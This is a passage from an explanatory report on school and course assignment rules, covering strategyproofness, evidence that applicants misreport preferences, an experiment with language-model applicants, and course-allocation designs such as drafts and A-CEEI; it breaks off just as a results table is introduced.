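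Taiwan's high school system, introduced nationwide in 2014, is closely related to the rules once used in Boston and Chicago. It deducts points from a student's score at schools lower on her list. Suppose the deduction is one point for a second choice. A student with 90 points then competes for her second choice with 89, and loses to a student with 89.5 who listed it first. Taiwan kept the system despite large demonstrations in its first year, although public anger about having to guess had been enough to end those rules in Boston and Chicago.

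The US Army assigns graduating cadets to branches such as infantry or aviation, partly by a merit ranking. Cadets could raise their priority at a branch by offering to serve three more years. Under West Point's rule for the class of 2020, a cadet who made this offer could owe the extra years even if she would have got the branch without it, so cadets had to guess whether an offer was necessary. After earlier attempts at reform had failed, the Army adopted a strategyproof design by Sönmez and his colleagues, under which a cadet owes the extra years only if she needed the offer to get the branch.

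Manipulation had also made the Army analysts' evidence less reliable. Pathak and Sönmez mention a study that linked the shortage of minority officers in senior ranks to differences in the branches cadets had listed. The cadets had submitted those lists under a highly manipulable rule, so nobody could tell how closely the lists reflected their real preferences.

### What an honest ranking leaves out

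The most serious objection to these reforms, made by Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda in 2011, is that the Boston mechanism lets families show how much they want a school. Suppose three children compete for one seat each at Elm, Oak and Ash. All three prefer Elm to Oak and Oak to Ash, and a lottery alone sets their priority. The numbers measure how much each child values each school.

| Child | Elm | Oak | Ash |
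|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Hugo | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Ines | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, all three submit the same honest list, so each has a one-in-three chance of each school, worth about 33 on average. Under the Boston mechanism, Ines can list Oak first and be sure of getting it, which is worth 40 to her. Gita and Hugo then each have an even chance of Elm, worth 45 on average. All three are better off, and none of them can gain by submitting a different list. Listing a popular school first risks losing the next choice, so Ines, who minds missing Elm least, gives up her chance of it.

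Pathak and Sönmez reply that such comparisons depend heavily on the details of the example, because the Boston mechanism's results depend on the strategies families choose. Here, Ines has to know that Gita and Hugo will both list Elm. If she wrongly expects one of them to list Oak, she may list Elm herself, and the gain disappears.

New Haven, Connecticut, offered a test of how well families make such predictions. The city used a version of the Boston mechanism. According to Chicago Booth, a child who missed his first choice under this system was not guaranteed a place even at his sister's school.

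In a study published in 2020, Adam Kapor, Chris Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed families in the city and matched their answers to the admissions records. They summarise it in Microeconomic Insights' *Research lessons for practical school choice policy*. Families chose strategically, in that they were more likely to list their favourite school first when they thought their chances there were good. But their estimates of those chances were wrong by 30 to 40 percentage points on average, and the researchers found no systematic relationship between a family's true chance at its favourite school and whether it listed that school first.

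The researchers then used the survey and the applications to estimate how much families valued each school, and calculated total welfare under each rule. Deferred acceptance did better given the beliefs families actually held, but the Boston mechanism would have done better if those beliefs had been accurate. The intensity objection is therefore sound in principle, but in New Haven the benefit of expressing intensity was smaller than the welfare lost to families' mistakes. The result also bears on the West Zone group's proposal to inform parents and keep the algorithm. Keeping the Boston mechanism would have been justified if better information had removed the errors, but families would have needed to know far more than which schools were popular.

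This study also exposes a weakness in earlier research. Economists without data on beliefs usually assume that families judge their chances correctly. When Kapor and his co-authors made that assumption about New Haven, their conclusion reversed and the Boston mechanism looked better. They report that their findings led the city to adopt deferred acceptance in 2019. The timing fits, but this is their own account of their influence.

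### Caps on the length of the list

Strategyproofness holds only if students can list every school they would accept, and few districts have allowed that. Records collected by Pathak and Sönmez show that most reforms replaced one rule that capped the number of schools a student could list with another that also did.

| Place | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | Boston mechanism, 3 schools | Deferred acceptance, 3 schools (2005), then 4 (2010) |
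| Kent | Boston mechanism, 3 schools | Deferred acceptance, 4 schools (2007) |
| Ghana | Deferred acceptance, 3 schools | The same rule with 4 schools (2007), then 6 (2008) |
| Chicago | Boston mechanism, 4 schools | Selection in score order, 4 schools (2009), then 6 (2010) |
| Denver | Boston mechanism, 2 schools | Deferred acceptance, 5 schools (2012) |

When there is a cap on how many schools a student can rank, she has to decide which to leave out, and that depends on her chances of getting in. This made it awkward for officials to advise applicants. Chicago's 2009 letter recommended that they rank schools honestly, "while also identifying schools where they have a reasonable chance of acceptance". The second half of that advice would be unnecessary under a strategyproof rule.

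New York adopted deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003. The city let students list up to 12 of more than 500 programmes and told them to rank their choices "according to your true preferences". Once a student has settled on 12 programmes, she can do no better than to follow this advice, but it does not help her decide which 12 to list.

Between 20 and 30 per cent of New York applicants filled all 12 lines. Bonkoungou and Nesterov cite data in which about a quarter did so, while only about 5 per cent listed nine, ten or eleven programmes. They infer that about a fifth of students had more acceptable programmes than they could list, because the numbers should fall gradually as lists get longer if the cap is not binding. The guarantee that New York's officials relied on did not hold for these students, and the advice to be honest could mislead them.

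Pathak and Sönmez prove that letting students list more schools makes deferred acceptance less manipulable. Bonkoungou and Nesterov show that, if students report honestly, longer lists also never increase the number of students who miss out on a school they prefer and have high enough priority to enter.

Under a strategyproof rule, beliefs about admission are irrelevant to how families order their list, but they still affect when families stop looking for schools to add, even if the form has no limit. Chile uses deferred acceptance, and a survey of about 50,000 families there, which Microeconomic Insights also describes, found that only 17 per cent knew a lot about a randomly chosen school within two kilometres of home. Families most often said they had not added more schools because they expected a place at one already on their list. Applicants at risk of getting no place overestimated their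 chances by about 30 percentage points. Since 2018, the application website has warned anyone whose risk of getting no place is 30 per cent or more. The warning led about 22 per cent of those who saw it to add at least one school, and their risk fell by 58 per cent.

### How far the reforms spread

Boston still used deferred acceptance when Sönmez revised his history in October 2025. Other American districts that have adopted it include Denver, Newark, New Orleans, Tulsa and Washington, D.C. Seattle, however, returned to the Boston mechanism in 2009 after a decade without it. Sönmez also counts the countries worldwide where at least some jurisdictions used each rule in 2024.

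| Level of education | Deferred acceptance | Boston mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 17 countries | 50 countries |
| Secondary | 21 countries | 47 countries |
| Higher | 32 countries | 11 countries |

After two decades of reform, the Boston mechanism is still more common than deferred acceptance for children's schools. Sönmez suggests that deferred acceptance dominates in higher education because universities more often rank applicants by exam results, which makes justified envy harder to tolerate. Strategyproofness cannot explain the difference, because it protects applicants equally at both levels.

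## How people report when honesty is their best strategy

A strategyproof rule makes honesty safe, as Boston's officials wanted. But families may not realize this, and a family that misreports may be no worse off, since a false list may lead to the same place as an honest one.

### Doctors and psychologists

Few applicants have better reasons to report honestly than American medical students. The residency match's website explains that honesty is the best policy, and medical schools advise their students. For *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones (2016) surveyed students at 23 medical schools after they submitted their 2012 lists and before they learned the results. Of the 579 who answered, 17 per cent said their list did not exactly match their true order of preference.

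Only 5 per cent said they had chosen their list strategically. Another 11 per cent gave a different reason, often a partner or a location, and may have taken "preferences" to mean only professional preferences. Rees-Jones therefore treats the 5 per cent as the clearer sign of misunderstanding. Their strategy was very unlikely to have helped them. In simulations of the match, at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could have gained by misreporting.

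People who answer a voluntary survey may be unusual, and some may not admit to misreporting. *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018) describes an experiment that measured misreporting directly. In it, 1,714 medical students who had just been through the match did a similar task with money at stake, and 23 per cent misreported their preferences.

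Israel's match for graduate places in psychology provides direct evidence of misreporting in real applications. Since 2014 it has used a variant of deferred acceptance in which applicants rank funded and unfunded places at the same programme separately. Funding brings prestige as well as money and comes with no conditions, so hardly anyone could prefer the unfunded place. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme with both kinds. In 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, although the organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was safe. The true rate of misreporting may be much higher, because this test detects only one kind. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching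 mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, also cite field evidence of misreporting that Shorrer and Sóvágó collected in Hungary.

Some of the Israeli applicants lost funding through their mistake. But applicants whom no programme would accept on any terms were twice as likely to make the same mistake, and it could not hurt them. To find out whether poor prospects themselves cause misreporting, Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li. Subjects ranked money prizes that were worth the same to everyone, and a priority order decided who got first pick. Each subject first received a strong hint about her position in that order. Nearly 30 per cent of the lists were false, and the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after the worst hint as after the best. Misreporting was associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings.

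### An experiment with parents

Most laboratory studies of school choice use university students, who do not choose schools for children. For *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), Freer, Klein and Ortega recruited 324 parents from around Colchester in England and 216 students. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. A participant earned £55 for a place at her top school, £40 for her second, and so on down to £2 for her last. For each school, she could see the number of seats, how many people had higher priority than she did, and how many others had it as their top school. Everyone ranked all seven schools once. The instructions explained the procedure but did not advise anyone to be honest.

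The parents were divided equally among three rules. One was deferred acceptance. The other two are Pareto efficient if everyone is honest, but neither is strategyproof. All the students used deferred acceptance. Half of them were offered the same payments as the parents, and the other half were offered half as much.

- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance first runs deferred acceptance. It then makes the places final at any school that rejected no one, removes those schools and students, and starts again with the rest. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, West rejected no one, so Cara stays there. Without her application to North, Ann and Ben both get their first choices.
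- The rank-minimising rule ignores priorities. It counts 1 for a first choice, 2 for a second and so on, and picks the assignment with the lowest total.

| Share of parents who | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked honestly | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Got a worse place by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Got a better place by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
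| Had justified envy, judged by true preferences | 14% | 29% | 51% |

The differences in honesty are small enough to be chance, so strategyproofness did not make these parents more honest. Students were no more honest than the parents, with 22 per cent reporting honestly under deferred acceptance.

Most parents understood the procedure, and about 88 per cent passed a quiz on it within ten minutes. Parents seldom made the most blatant mistake, ranking another school above a favourite that was certain to admit them. Under deferred acceptance, only one of the 24 parents who could have made this mistake did so, compared with 16 of 48 students. Participants who scored higher on a pattern-recognition test were less honest under every rule. An earlier experiment cited by Hassidim and colleagues found the opposite, so the link between ability and honesty remains uncertain.

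The comparison between the three rules is more informative than the 26 per cent figure alone, because parents under all three faced the same schools, payments and priorities. The figure does not estimate how many parents are honest in real school systems, which often advise honesty. Other laboratory studies of deferred acceptance have found rates of honesty from 16 per cent to above 90 per cent.

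That comparison also shows how much the efficiency guarantees depended on honest reports. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance always produces a Pareto efficient result when the lists are honest. When Freer and colleagues combined the parents' actual lists into thousands of simulated markets, the result was Pareto efficient in under 3 per cent of them. Even when they replaced enough lists to make 90 per cent honest, it was efficient in only 72 per cent of markets. Strategyproofness doesn't depend on other families' honesty, because an honest list is a family's best strategy whatever the others submit.

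### Why most misreports changed nothing

Under deferred acceptance, 80 of the 108 parents misreported, but only 14 got a different place as a result. The rule itself explains much of this. Under any strategyproof rule, the priorities and everyone else's lists determine which schools a student could get, and she receives whichever of those she ranks highest, since otherwise she could gain by submitting a different list. How she ranks the schools she could not get does not affect her own place. Two common misreports in the experiment were moving a school down because it seemed out of reach and moving a popular school up, and neither changes the student's place if she could not have got that school anyway.

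If Ben and Cara report honestly, Ann can get North or West, but not South. If she swaps South and North on her list, she still gets North. If she swaps North and West, she gets West, her last choice. Losses from misreporting were uncommon but large, averaging 2.4 places in the parent's own ranking. Under the rank-minimising rule, every position on the list counts towards the total, so moving a school that is out of reach can still affect where a child goes.

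Cara gets West whatever she lists, so she loses nothing by giving up on North and listing West first. Ann and Ben then both get their first choices, but Cara has justified envy of Ben, just as she does under top trading cycles. Deferred acceptance never produces justified envy relative to the lists people submit, but it can produce justified envy relative to people's true preferences when someone misreports as Cara does.

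A rule can therefore limit the harm from mistakes without getting people to report honestly. That alone doesn't make it a good rule, since a lottery that ignored people's lists would make every false list harmless. Mistakes can also do considerable harm under a strategyproof rule, as they did to Li's subjects. Freer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can prove in general that deferred acceptance tolerates typical mistakes.

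### Leaving out schools that seem out of reach

If an applicant is certain that a school will reject her, she loses nothing by leaving it out, so the omission may not be a mistake. This would explain why people with poor prospects misreport most. It also fits evidence from Japanese daycare applications. Kamada, Kojima and Matsushita (2025), in *The Walras-Bowley Lecture*, compared four accounts of how families fill in their lists. In the account that fit best, families make an optimistic forecast of the score each daycare will require and leave out any that still seem impossible. However, the forms have room for only five or ten choices, so the rule is not strategyproof.

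Some applicants may also want to avoid disappointment. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) argues that some people misreport deliberately because they feel losses more strongly than gains. If this is right, the theorem's assumption that students care only about their final place is wrong for these people, and explaining the rule better would not change their lists. As evidence, the paper notes that the same people reported honestly or dishonestly depending on the score experimenters gave them. But a person who wrongly believed that an ambitious first choice would hurt her chances would also misreport mainly when her score was low. Hassidim and colleagues think misunderstanding is the more likely explanation for what they saw in Israel. In 73 of their 137 cases, the applicant included the funded place but ranked it below the unfunded one, so the misreport did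 not even shorten the list.

Leaving a school off the list is harmless only if the applicant is right about their chances of getting in. In Mexico City, students apply to high schools before they know the test score that will determine their priority. Researchers told some of them how well they could expect to do on the test. Students who had underestimated themselves tended to add academic schools to their lists and were more likely to get into one. Without that information, some of them would have missed out on a place they wanted because they hadn't listed the school.

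Even omissions that don't harm applicants can mislead anyone who studies the lists. If weaker students leave out a selective school, officials who judge demand by counting applications will underestimate the school's popularity. Economists made a similar mistake in several studies that predicted the effects of deferred acceptance by assuming that both sincere and sophisticated families would be honest under it. Applicants in the Israeli data appear to include a third group, who misreport under any rule. Strategyproofness was misleading, in the sense used here, for analysts who read submitted lists as true preferences. Che and colleagues describe methods that instead infer preferences by assuming that the final assignment is stable. Leaving out a school that would have rejected the applicant anyway does not undermine this assumption.

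### Why honesty is hard to recognise

In 2017 Li proposed a stricter property, obvious strategyproofness, to identify procedures in which people can easily see that honesty is best. A procedure has this property if, whenever a person has to act, the worst result she could get by being honest is at least as good as the best she could get by being dishonest. Formally, let P and P′ be two sets of reports that bring person i to the same decision point, where she acts on her true preferences in P and acts differently in P′. She must like φᵢ(P) at least as much as φᵢ(P′). Ordinary strategyproofness requires this only when everyone else's reports are the same in P and P′.

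Serial dictatorship has the property if people choose in turn. When a student's turn comes, she takes her favourite room among those left, and no other action could get her a better one. If everyone submits a full list in advance, the result is the same but the mechanism no longer has the property. An honest list might get a student her third choice if others choose one way, and listing her second choice first might get her that room if they choose another way. To see that honesty is still best, she has to compare the two lists separately for each set of choices that others might make.

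Ashlagi and Gonczarowski prove that stable matching cannot have this property in general. Their proof uses three students, here called Kim, Leo and Mia, and three schools with one seat each, here called Hill, Lake and Park. From first to last, Hill ranks the students Kim, Leo, Mia; Lake ranks them Leo, Mia, Kim; and Park ranks them Mia, Kim, Leo. Each student has one of two possible rankings of the schools.

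| Student | One possible ranking | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Lake, Hill, Park | Park, Lake, Hill |
| Leo | Park, Lake, Hill | Hill, Park, Lake |
| Mia | Lake, Hill, Park | Hill, Park, Lake |

Any procedure must ask one student about her ranking before it has learned anything about the other two. The example is symmetrical, so suppose that student is Kim, whose true ranking is Lake, Hill, Park. A stable and strategyproof rule must produce the same results as deferred acceptance.

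| The other students' rankings | Kim is honest | Kim claims to prefer Park |
|---|---|---|
| Leo puts Park first, Mia puts Lake first | Hill | Park |
| Leo and Mia both put Hill first | Lake | Lake |

In each row, honesty is at least as good as lying for Kim. But she prefers her best result from lying, Lake, to her worst result from honesty, Hill. The procedure is therefore strategyproof but not obviously strategyproof. The same problem arises in any larger market that contains three such schools and students, and it almost certainly arises in large markets with random priorities.

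### Making it easier to see

The proof allows some exceptions. If every school ranks applicants by the same exam score, officials can let students choose in score order, which is stable and obviously strategyproof. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski extend this exception to priorities that differ between schools but contain no cycle. A cycle occurs when one school ranks students a, b and c in that order and another ranks c above a. In Li's experiments, most mistakes disappeared when people chose in turn. Officials can't use this method where priorities depend on siblings and addresses, since these usually produce cycles. Choosing in turn could also take a long time in a match with thousands of applicants.

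For other cases, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski conclude that there may be no way to describe deferred acceptance that makes its strategyproofness more apparent, so participants will need to trust the advice they receive. That conclusion depends on Li's definition capturing what people find easy, which Zhang (2026) doubts in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*. For example, if White has a winning strategy in chess, the game is obviously strategyproof for White by that definition, even though people don't find chess easy.

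Zhang proposes that people can also recognise the best strategy by comparing options that differ only slightly, such as two ranked lists that differ by one swap of adjacent schools. Suppose Ann prefers North to West but has put West just above North. Swapping them matters only if every school higher on her list rejects her and both of these would take her, in which case she gets North instead of West. Correcting the order can help her but can't hurt her. She can reach her honest list from any starting point by repeating such swaps, without considering everything that others might do. An application website could guide her by asking, for each adjacent pair, which school she would take if both offered her a place.

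The best evidence for this idea comes from auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, but many bid more. They do better when a clock raises the price and each bidder decides when to drop out, a procedure that is obviously strategyproof. In a 2022 experiment, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch had subjects submit sealed bids and then watch a clock carry them out. This version was not obviously strategyproof, yet it removed about half of the difference in mistakes between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction that showed when rivals dropped out. Letting people decide as the price rose removed only a further 12 per cent, which could be chance. Bidders may also have learned from experience by watching the clock, and Zhang has not yet run an experiment designed to test the theory.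 No one has yet shown that pairwise questions would make school applicants more honest. But such help might be needed, since most of the Colchester parents could follow the steps of deferred acceptance and still did not rank honestly.

### Language models as applicants

People may increasingly ask AI systems to apply on their behalf. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, as applicants. The models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025. Five simulated applicants competed for five places, and each could see everyone's preferences and the priorities.

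Under deferred acceptance, the models ranked honestly 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people who faced the same preferences and instructions in an earlier experiment. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, the figures were 87 per cent for the models and about 70 per cent for people. As theory predicts, the models were more honest under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof, but people were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version. The models were almost always honest under random serial dictatorship.

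The models did worse under top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof. Gemini's rate of honest reporting was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Gemini seems to have had the difficulty that Boston's officials feared families would have with this rule. The models sometimes named rules and their dominant strategies unprompted, so their honesty may come partly from what they had read about famous rules. GPT was less honest when the same problem was described as being about jobs than when it was described as being about high schools or nurseries, although the theorem applies equally to all three.

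Under the Boston mechanism, the models often misreported their preferences, and many got better places by doing so. They had full information about their rivals, which real families lack. When they tried to game the efficiency-adjusted rule, they often ended up worse off, as the parents did.

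## When strategyproofness costs too much

A strategyproof rule for school places can also be stable, as deferred acceptance is, or Pareto efficient, as top trading cycles is. Designers have much less choice when each person receives several things, as students do when they register for courses. Without payments, the only rules that are both strategyproof and Pareto efficient are essentially dictatorships, in which one person takes everything she wants before the next person takes anything.

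The word "essentially" stands in for an extra condition, such as nonbossiness, which means that no one can change what others get without changing what she gets herself. *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (Pápai 2001) considers rules that can produce every possible assignment, a requirement that usually follows from Pareto efficiency. It proves that the strategyproof and nonbossy ones are exactly the sequential dictatorships. In a sequential dictatorship, the first person's choices may determine who goes second, whereas a serial dictatorship fixes the order in advance. *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems* (Ehlers and Klaus 2003) reaches the same conclusion about efficient rules that no group can exploit by misreporting together. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that with only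 two people, strategyproofness and efficiency alone force a dictatorship.

Top trading cycles avoids this result because each student wants only one seat and leaves once she has traded for it. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) explains that a person who wants several items stays in the market after her first trade, so that trade can affect what she can get later. She may then gain by misreporting the order of her preferences. A dictator has no such reason to lie, because she takes everything at once.

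### Two students and four courses

The natural alternative to a dictatorship is a draft, the procedure American sports leagues use to share out new players. Participants take turns choosing one item at a time, and the order often reverses after each round. Coreno and Balbuzanov (2022) note that people have also used drafts to divide political positions and the property of divorcing couples.

Suppose Nora and Omar each need two courses, and four courses have one seat left each. The numbers measure how much each student values each course, and a student's value for a schedule is the sum of their values for its courses.

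| Student | Finance | Negotiation | Statistics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Omar | 6 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Under random serial dictatorship, a coin toss decides who chooses first. The winner takes Finance and Negotiation, worth 16, and the loser gets Statistics and Law, worth 3, so each student can expect 9.5. If they use a draft instead and Nora goes first, she takes Finance, Omar takes Negotiation and then Statistics, and Nora gets Law. Her schedule is worth 11 and his is worth 12. If Omar goes first, the totals are reversed, so each can expect 11.5. Before the coin toss, both students would prefer the draft, even if neither minds taking risks.

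The dictatorship's result is still Pareto efficient, because after the coin toss nobody can help the loser without hurting the winner. Economists call this ex-post efficiency. It is judged after the lottery, so it doesn't measure how good the lottery itself was.

The draft's weakness is that Omar can sometimes gain by misreporting his preferences. Suppose he now values Law at 10, Finance at 6, Negotiation at 2 and Statistics at 1. If he goes first and chooses honestly, he takes Law, Nora takes Finance and Negotiation, and he is left with Statistics, for a total of 11. If he takes Finance first instead, Nora takes Negotiation and Statistics, and he still gets Law, for a total of 16. If Nora goes first, she takes Finance, and Omar gets Law and Negotiation whichever list he submits. Listing Finance first therefore helps him if he goes first and makes no difference if Nora does. When it helps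 him, he gains 5 points and Nora loses 8.

### Harvard Business School's draft

Whether a draft is better than a dictatorship in practice depends on how much students game it and how much that hurts them. Harvard Business School had the data to measure both. Since the mid-1990s it has used a draft to assign about 9,000 course seats a year to about 900 second-year students. Each student submits a ranked list, and a computer uses it to choose courses for her. The computer draws a random order for the first round, reverses it for the second, and keeps alternating until students have ten courses each. Students can then swap courses for any that still have room.

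For the 2005–06 academic year, the school also had a survey from May in which students named their favourite courses. Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, compared the survey with the lists students submitted and found that students manipulated the draft, causing significant harm. As in Omar's case, the best strategy was to move popular courses up the list and leave courses that would still have seats until later. To do this, students needed to know only which courses were likely to fill.

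The researchers then used the survey preferences to simulate two alternatives that Harvard never ran. One was the same draft with honest students, and the other was random serial dictatorship. The researchers assumed students would be honest under random serial dictatorship because it is strategyproof. Budish and Cantillon's web appendix (2011) gives the results for the published article.

| Rule | Got their favourite course | Got all ten of their favourites | Average rank of courses received |
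|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest lists | 82.2% | 1.5% | 7.66 |
| Draft, lists as submitted | 63.3% | 2.2% | 7.99 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 49.0% | 29.7% | 8.74 |

A lower average rank is better, and 5.5 would mean everyone got all ten favourites. Strategic behaviour kept many students from getting their favourite course, but replacing the draft with the strategyproof rule would have kept many more from getting theirs. Budish and Cantillon's working paper (2010) had put the three shares at 83, 60 and 47 per cent, and people still quote those figures.

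Budish and Cantillon attribute the dictatorship's poor result to what they call callousness. A student with a good lottery number picks her second, third and tenth courses without regard to whether they are someone else's first choice. Nora does this when she takes Negotiation, which adds 6 to her schedule and would have added 10 to Omar's. The middle column of the table shows that nearly 30 per cent of Harvard students would have had a perfect schedule under the dictatorship, leaving the others to choose from what remained.

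Callousness harms students even if they are risk-neutral, though risk aversion makes the harm worse. Suppose courses fall into tiers, and the courses within each tier are equally popular overall. A student then gets the same number of top-tier courses on average under either rule. The draft always gives her the top-tier courses she likes best. Under the dictatorship, she sometimes gets extra top-tier courses she likes less and sometimes misses her favorites, so she loses more in the bad draws than she gains in the good ones.

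Students' preferences might have changed between the survey in May and the real draft in July, which would make honest students look strategic. Budish and Cantillon therefore repeated the analysis with lists from a trial run held ten days after the survey. The shares getting their favourite course were 83.7, 60.8 and 48.2 per cent, so changes in preferences cannot explain much of the difference.

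A more serious limitation is that the students ranked single courses, not whole schedules. For 98 per cent of students, the researchers could not tell which rule the student would have preferred if they assumed only that students prefer schedules with better individual courses. They therefore had to make an assumption about how much each place on the list was worth. When they assumed that students cared about the average rank of their courses, between 81 and 93 per cent preferred the draft as played to the dictatorship, depending on how the researchers reconstructed honest preferences. Their model also does not account for courses that are worth more or less when taken together. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) allows for one such case, in which a course adds less to a schedule the more courses a student already has.

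Strategic play also left some students holding seats they would have gained by swapping. A student might list Finance first because she expects her favourite course to still be available in the next round, then lose that favourite to someone who would have preferred Finance. In the 2010 working paper, a computer search of the draft's results found mutually beneficial trades involving 84 per cent of students and 15 per cent of course seats. The dictatorship would have left no such trades, but most students would still have expected to do worse under it.

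Harvard chose the draft because it seemed fair and efficient, so this report classes strategyproofness as ignored in this case. The evidence supports the school's choice between these two rules, but it does not show that gaming was harmless, since students would have done even better under the same draft if everyone had been honest.

### Drafts that do the strategising

Budish and Cantillon proposed a way to recover part of that loss. In their "proxy draft", students report their preferences, the school draws the order, and a computer plays the draft strategically for everyone. It starts with a student's favourite course and assigns it to her last turn before the course fills. It then does the same for her second favourite with the turns she has left, and so on. In Omar's second example, it would use his first turn for Finance and save Law for his last.

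In a large class, a student cannot gain by lying to this computer, because her own list hardly affects when courses fill. In simulations with the Harvard data, the proxy draft did better than the draft as students had played it. Judged by average rank, 60 per cent of students preferred the proxy draft and 39 per cent preferred the draft as played. The proxy draft did worse than the same draft with honest lists, because the computers compete strategically on students' behalf.

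Caspari (2020), in *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment*, makes a draft fully strategyproof by dividing the items into sets and having people take turns choosing from one set at a time. If Finance and Negotiation form one set, and Statistics and Law another, Nora and Omar each get one course from each set, and neither has any reason to choose anything but their favourite available course. The result can be inefficient, because a student can't give up both Statistics and Law to get both Finance and Negotiation, even if both students would agree to it. How much this matters depends on how well the organiser divides the items.

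### Nearly equal budgets

Eric Budish made a more ambitious proposal, which was to weaken both strategyproofness and efficiency slightly to make schedules much more equal. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) illustrates the fairness he wanted with two people who share a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. A dictator takes both diamonds. A fairer division gives one person the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the other the small diamond and the pretty rock. This division is envy-free up to one good (EF1), because any envy would disappear if the big diamond were removed.

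His rule is called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI.

1. Students report which schedules they prefer.
2. Each student receives a budget of artificial money. The budgets are random and nearly equal, but no two are the same.
3. A computer searches for a price for each course at which demand roughly matches the number of seats.
4. Each student gets the schedule she likes best among those she can afford.

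The budgets must differ slightly because if two students with the same budget both want the last seat in a course, any price that lets one buy it lets the other buy it too. With budgets of 100 and 101, a price of 101 lets only the student with the larger budget buy the seat.

Even then, prices may leave some courses slightly too full or too empty. The total error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between demand and seats, counting only courses with a positive price. Budish proved that some set of prices always keeps this error at or below √(kM/2), where k is the number of courses a student takes and M is the number on offer. The limit does not grow with the number of students. For a semester at Harvard with five courses per student and 50 on offer, it is about 11. That allows an error of 11 seats in one course, or three seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats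 in total.

The rule is not strategyproof, because a student's report can affect prices. Budish showed that it is "strategyproof in the large", which means that the most a student can expect to gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of students grows. If she reports truthfully, the computer buys her the best schedule within her budget at any given prices. A false report could therefore help her only by changing the prices, and one student among thousands can barely do that.

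This weaker property still excludes many rules. Harvard's draft fails it because the incentive to misreport doesn't shrink as the number of students grows. If Finance always fills in the first round and Law always has seats until the last, Omar should list Finance first even if he prefers Law, however many students take part.

Budish also tested the rule on the Harvard preferences. Students did better than they had in the actual draft, but slightly worse than they would have if everyone in the draft had reported their preferences honestly.

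### Course Match at Wharton

The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, had assigned courses since 1996 through an auction in which students bid artificial money, or points. Several other universities used similar auctions. Budish found a basic mistake in these auctions, which treated leftover points as if students valued them.

Suppose a student has 1,000 points and bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 for four courses, in proportion to what each is worth to her. If the prices are 900, 250, 100 and 75, she loses every auction, although her 1,000 points would have bought the first and third courses. Unspent money would still be useful to her, but unspent points will soon be worthless, so honest bidding was a bad strategy.

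Wharton's students were dissatisfied with the auction, and the school replaced it after an experiment with A-CEEI. *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?* (Budish and Kessler, 2017) credits the experiment with the change. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the new system, which served about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Students rated the courses on a website, and the computer solved billions of small optimisation problems to find prices. Surveys before and after the change showed large gains in students' satisfaction and in how fair they thought the system was.

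These surveys compare A-CEEI with a flawed auction, not with a draft or a dictatorship. They also cannot show how much of the gain came from better incentives, because Wharton changed several things at once, including how students described their preferences. The designers emphasised satisfaction, fairness and efficiency at least as much as honesty.

The system Wharton used also differed from the one in the theorem. The school could not put more students in a room than it would hold, so Course Match added two stages. After finding approximate prices, it raised them until no course was over capacity, which left empty seats in some popular courses. It then gave students extra budget, one at a time, to fill those seats. Nobody has shown that this last stage is strategyproof in the large, and a student whose turn came early could get an excellent course.

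### How a computer learned to game the rule

For years nobody could check whether students might gain by misreporting under A-CEEI in a real school, because computing prices just once could take a day on a group of powerful computers. The proof that these gains shrink offered little reassurance, because it assumes far more students than possible rankings of schedules, and the number of rankings is enormous even for a modest course list.

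Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, solved the speed problem first. Their program raises the prices of courses with too much demand and lowers the prices of those with too little. At each step it also searches for tiny changes to students' budgets that would make demand match supply exactly. In one case it found an exact solution in under a minute, while the previous commercial program had not finished after four hours. Exact solutions also removed the need for Course Match's two extra stages.

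They then searched for successful lies. For each student, their program treated her reported preferences as true and tried raising or lowering her reported value for one course at a time. If a change improved her schedule on average over five runs, the program kept it and tried another. Because five runs are very few, the researchers retested each promising lie in up to 200 more runs and discarded those whose gains could be due to chance.

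They compared Harvard's draft with three versions of their own rule for three business schools, one with about 150 students and two with about 500. The versions placed different limits on how the computer could adjust budgets. The table shows how many profitable lies the search found when it knew the other students' preferences.

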